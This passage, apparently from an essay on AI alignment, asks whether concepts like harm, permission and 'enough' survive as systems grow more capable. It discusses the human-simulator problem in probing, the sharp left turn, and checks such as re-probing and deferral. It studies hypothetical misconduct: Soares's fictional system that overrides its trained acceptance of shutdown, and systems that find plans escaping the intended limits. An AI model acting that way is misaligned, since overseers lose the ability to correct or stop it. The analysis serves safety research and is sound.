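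The same ambiguity affects probes. A network may represent both "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there". An engineer who fits a probe to people's labels can't tell which of these the probe detects unless the labels include cases where the two differ.

Even if a system keeps the concept of a diamond as it becomes more capable, training that favours simplicity could come to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The direct translator needs only a way of converting the system's concepts into human ones, whereas the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. But Christiano and colleagues argue that as the system's world model grows, the conversion may become longer while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For example, if the human simulator took 1,000 lines of code, and the direct translator took 200 plus another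 100 for each level of detail between the system's concepts and ours, the translator would be the longer of the two once there were more than eight levels.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a system with ever more levels of physical detail isn't realistic. They see more hope in penalising computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the system has already done. But this might fail if the training questions are easy enough for the human simulator to answer with little computation. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which part of a system's reasoning uses nothing people would recognise as a concept. The unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's late layers are consistent with such a mismatch but don't confirm it.

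### The hopeful view

The case for optimism is that a capable model needs the right concepts. According to *Alignment By Default*, any model that predicts the world well enough must contain human values, because people are part of the world. The main problem is then to find those values in the model. The same reasoning applies to limits on an AI's goals, since a system that can predict what people will sue over, grieve for or forbid has to represent something close to harm and permission.

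Much of the evidence fits this view. AlphaZero developed human chess concepts without training on human games, and the new concepts that Schut and colleagues found seemed to add to the old ones rather than replace them. A richer world model could even make a limit more effective. For example, a system that understands groundwater can protect a lake in ways its developers never thought of.

However, a system that predicts people well will also represent what people call harmful, what they notice and what makes them intervene. Human feedback fits these substitutes for harm at least as well as it fits harm. Predictive power is therefore a good reason to expect the system to have a concept of harm, but a much weaker reason to expect training to select that concept.

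The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems will share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tries to identify where he differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to understand the world through alien concepts, at least where it matters. But one can doubt that limits on an AI's goals will hold without expecting its concepts to be alien.

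### The doubtful view

Yudkowsky's main argument, which the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes at length, is that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, including any limits that developers have trained. He reasons that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the belief. Training does not similarly correct a goal that matches the training signal on the tested cases but departs from it elsewhere. There is roughly one accurate picture of the world, but many different goals are compatible with it.

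Soares describes how this might happen at a fictional company that trains a system in many games and simulations. The company teaches the system not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that its impact stays low, and to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that people can shut it down. Every test goes well. Later the system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering.

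Soares expects the system's abilities to carry over to these fields because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. Training doesn't reinforce the learned limits in this way. The limits also restrict what the system can achieve, since it can do very little once people switch it off. Soares therefore expects a capable system to find reasons to override its habit of allowing shutdown.

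A limit doesn't have to fail often for this to matter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 possible plans complies with the limit as the system reads it but violates the limit that the developers meant. A test of 1,000 random plans would miss the problem about 90% of the time. But if the system compares 100,000 plans, the probability that it comes across at least one such plan is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.99995.

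When the intended limit makes the goal harder to reach, plans that escape the limit tend to score well, so the system tends to choose one. A gap in the limit that random testing would almost never find can still be almost certain to affect the system's choice. The risk is smaller for a system that considers few plans or follows familiar procedures.

Critics have attacked the comparison with human evolution. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises Quintin Pope's argument that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. AI systems already learn from a vast store of human ideas, so Pope expects no comparable jump. The review replies that progress also depends on judging which ideas are good and building on them, and that AI systems could still make a jump when they can do this without people. Beren Millidge disagrees with Yudkowsky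 and argues that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities.

The forecast is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't think a model's good answers to moral questions are much evidence against it, and he acknowledges that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass important capability thresholds without such a break.

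KataGo only partly supports the doubtful view. It lost because it misjudged a ring, which is a failure of ability, so its losses don't show that limits generalise less well than abilities do. The forgotten puzzles in Leela, where a habit overrode the winning move, are more relevant, but that habit was part of playing well, not a limit anyone had set.

### The concepts that limits need

The evidence best fits the intermediate view that whether human-like concepts persist depends on the concept. Vision and language models increasingly agree on broad categories but agree little on fine distinctions. In Hong and colleagues' study, language models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness. Limits on AI goals often depend on harder distinctions like these.

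| Concept | Example of a limit | What decides a new case | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Change nothing that the task doesn't require | What the task was, and what would have happened otherwise | Stronger models rate causality more as people do, but their match to brain patterns shows no clear trend |
| Harm | Cause no injury or distress | Who is affected, and how badly | Probes for harmful requests survived further training but flagged many harmless prompts that sounded harmful |
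| Permission | Act only with the owner's consent | Who agreed to what, and whether they had the authority | Eight frontier models split evenly over the scope of one legal exemption |
| Enough | Stop when the tank is full enough | What the quantity is for | Most models' closeness scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of typical category members |

The theory of natural latents suggests why such concepts may be harder to preserve than "tree" or "rook". A concept is easiest to recover when many parts of the world carry the same information about it, as leaves, branches and roots are all evidence of a tree. Permission, however, may depend on a single signature, and two actions can be physically identical even though the owner agreed to only one of them. "Enough" is a point on a scale, and the scale doesn't determine where that point should be.

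People write about harm and permission constantly, in laws, contracts and complaints, so a language model sees many examples. This supports the hopeful view, since the examples probably give models good concepts of typical cases, and written disputes concentrate on difficult ones. But people write about cases they have noticed and understood, so text helps least when a system finds options nobody has considered.

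Developers could set limits only on things that are easy to measure, such as litres, hours or money. These concepts are likely to persist, but limits based on them may be further from the developers' purpose. For example, a cap on the litres drawn through one pump is easy to preserve but may do nothing to protect the lake. "Do not damage the lake" expresses the purpose better, but it depends much more on the network's learned concept of damage.

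To make useful forecasts from the intermediate view, researchers must specify in advance which concepts will persist. One testable version is that a concept persists if it is reflected in much of the data, many tasks require it, and training has included cases that distinguish it from competing concepts. Researchers could test this by choosing limits on AI goals whose concepts differ in these respects and comparing how well the limits hold as a system becomes more capable.

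### Precautions and their weaknesses

As a precaution, engineers could recheck the relevant concepts each time a system becomes more capable. They would apply the original probe, fit a new one, and change the representation to see whether the system's stopping point moves. They should compare each version with the first one as well as with its predecessor. If a concept's direction turned 20° further in the same plane at each of four steps, its directions in neighbouring versions would have a cosine similarity of cos 20° ≈ 0.94, but those in the first and last versions would have a similarity of only cos 80° ≈ 0.17.

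The objection is that a good result may show only that the concept still fits the old labels. *Ontology identification* mentions inspecting the system's model directly as another option, but notes that programmers might have to do this again each time the system's ontology shifts. Inspection would become harder if the system's concepts became less familiar. A system that learns continuously also has no obvious point at which to check it.

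Developers can look for cases where plausible readings of a limit disagree, decide what the limit should mean in each, and add those cases to the system's training and tests. If eight readings fit all the existing training data and each new case rules out half of those remaining, three cases are enough to leave only one.

This works only for readings that someone has thought of and cases that people can judge. In the vault example, the two reporters give different answers when the fake picture hides a theft, but people can't label that case correctly because they can't see the theft. Retraining on known cases may also leave related ones uncorrected, as KataGo's developers found.

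A system could also defer to people when the readings disagree. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong suggests that when a value has several reasonable extensions, a system should settle on a conservative mix of them. It would check with people at first and later continue without them where they could no longer give guidance. A stricter rule would require the system to ask unless every plausible reading permits the action, but then a single restrictive reading can block useful actions. For instance, if the town's cap might cover all the water delivered, the system could not use the well to increase the supply without asking.

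Deferral also requires the system to recognise that it might be wrong. Sadeghi and Becker tested a similar ability with 4,000 factual questions. For each question, a model gave one main answer and five sampled ones, and could answer "I don't know". They looked at questions the model never answered correctly, and called an error confident if the same wrong answer appeared in at least four of the five samples and uncertain if it appeared in at most two.

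Steering the models towards "unknown" raised the rate at which they declined to answer by 18–44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2–5 points on confident ones. Steering only on questions that a probe had flagged protected correct answers, but it met the study's criteria in just one of the three models. The study tested factual questions rather than limits on goals, but a system that confidently misreads a limit may similarly fail to ask for clarification.

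Even a system that tries to defer to people needs stable concepts of whom to ask and what counts as an answer. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical system that defined its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and then adopted a world model containing only quantum fields. It would no longer be able to find them. Soares would also expect deferral to fail like any other trained restraint, because a "no" prevents the system from achieving its aims.

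Developers can sometimes enforce deferral with an approval step or a valve that the system doesn't control. This suits limits on litres or spending, which a meter can measure. It is harder for limits involving harm or permission, because the person or system operating the control has to recognise which cases the limit covers.
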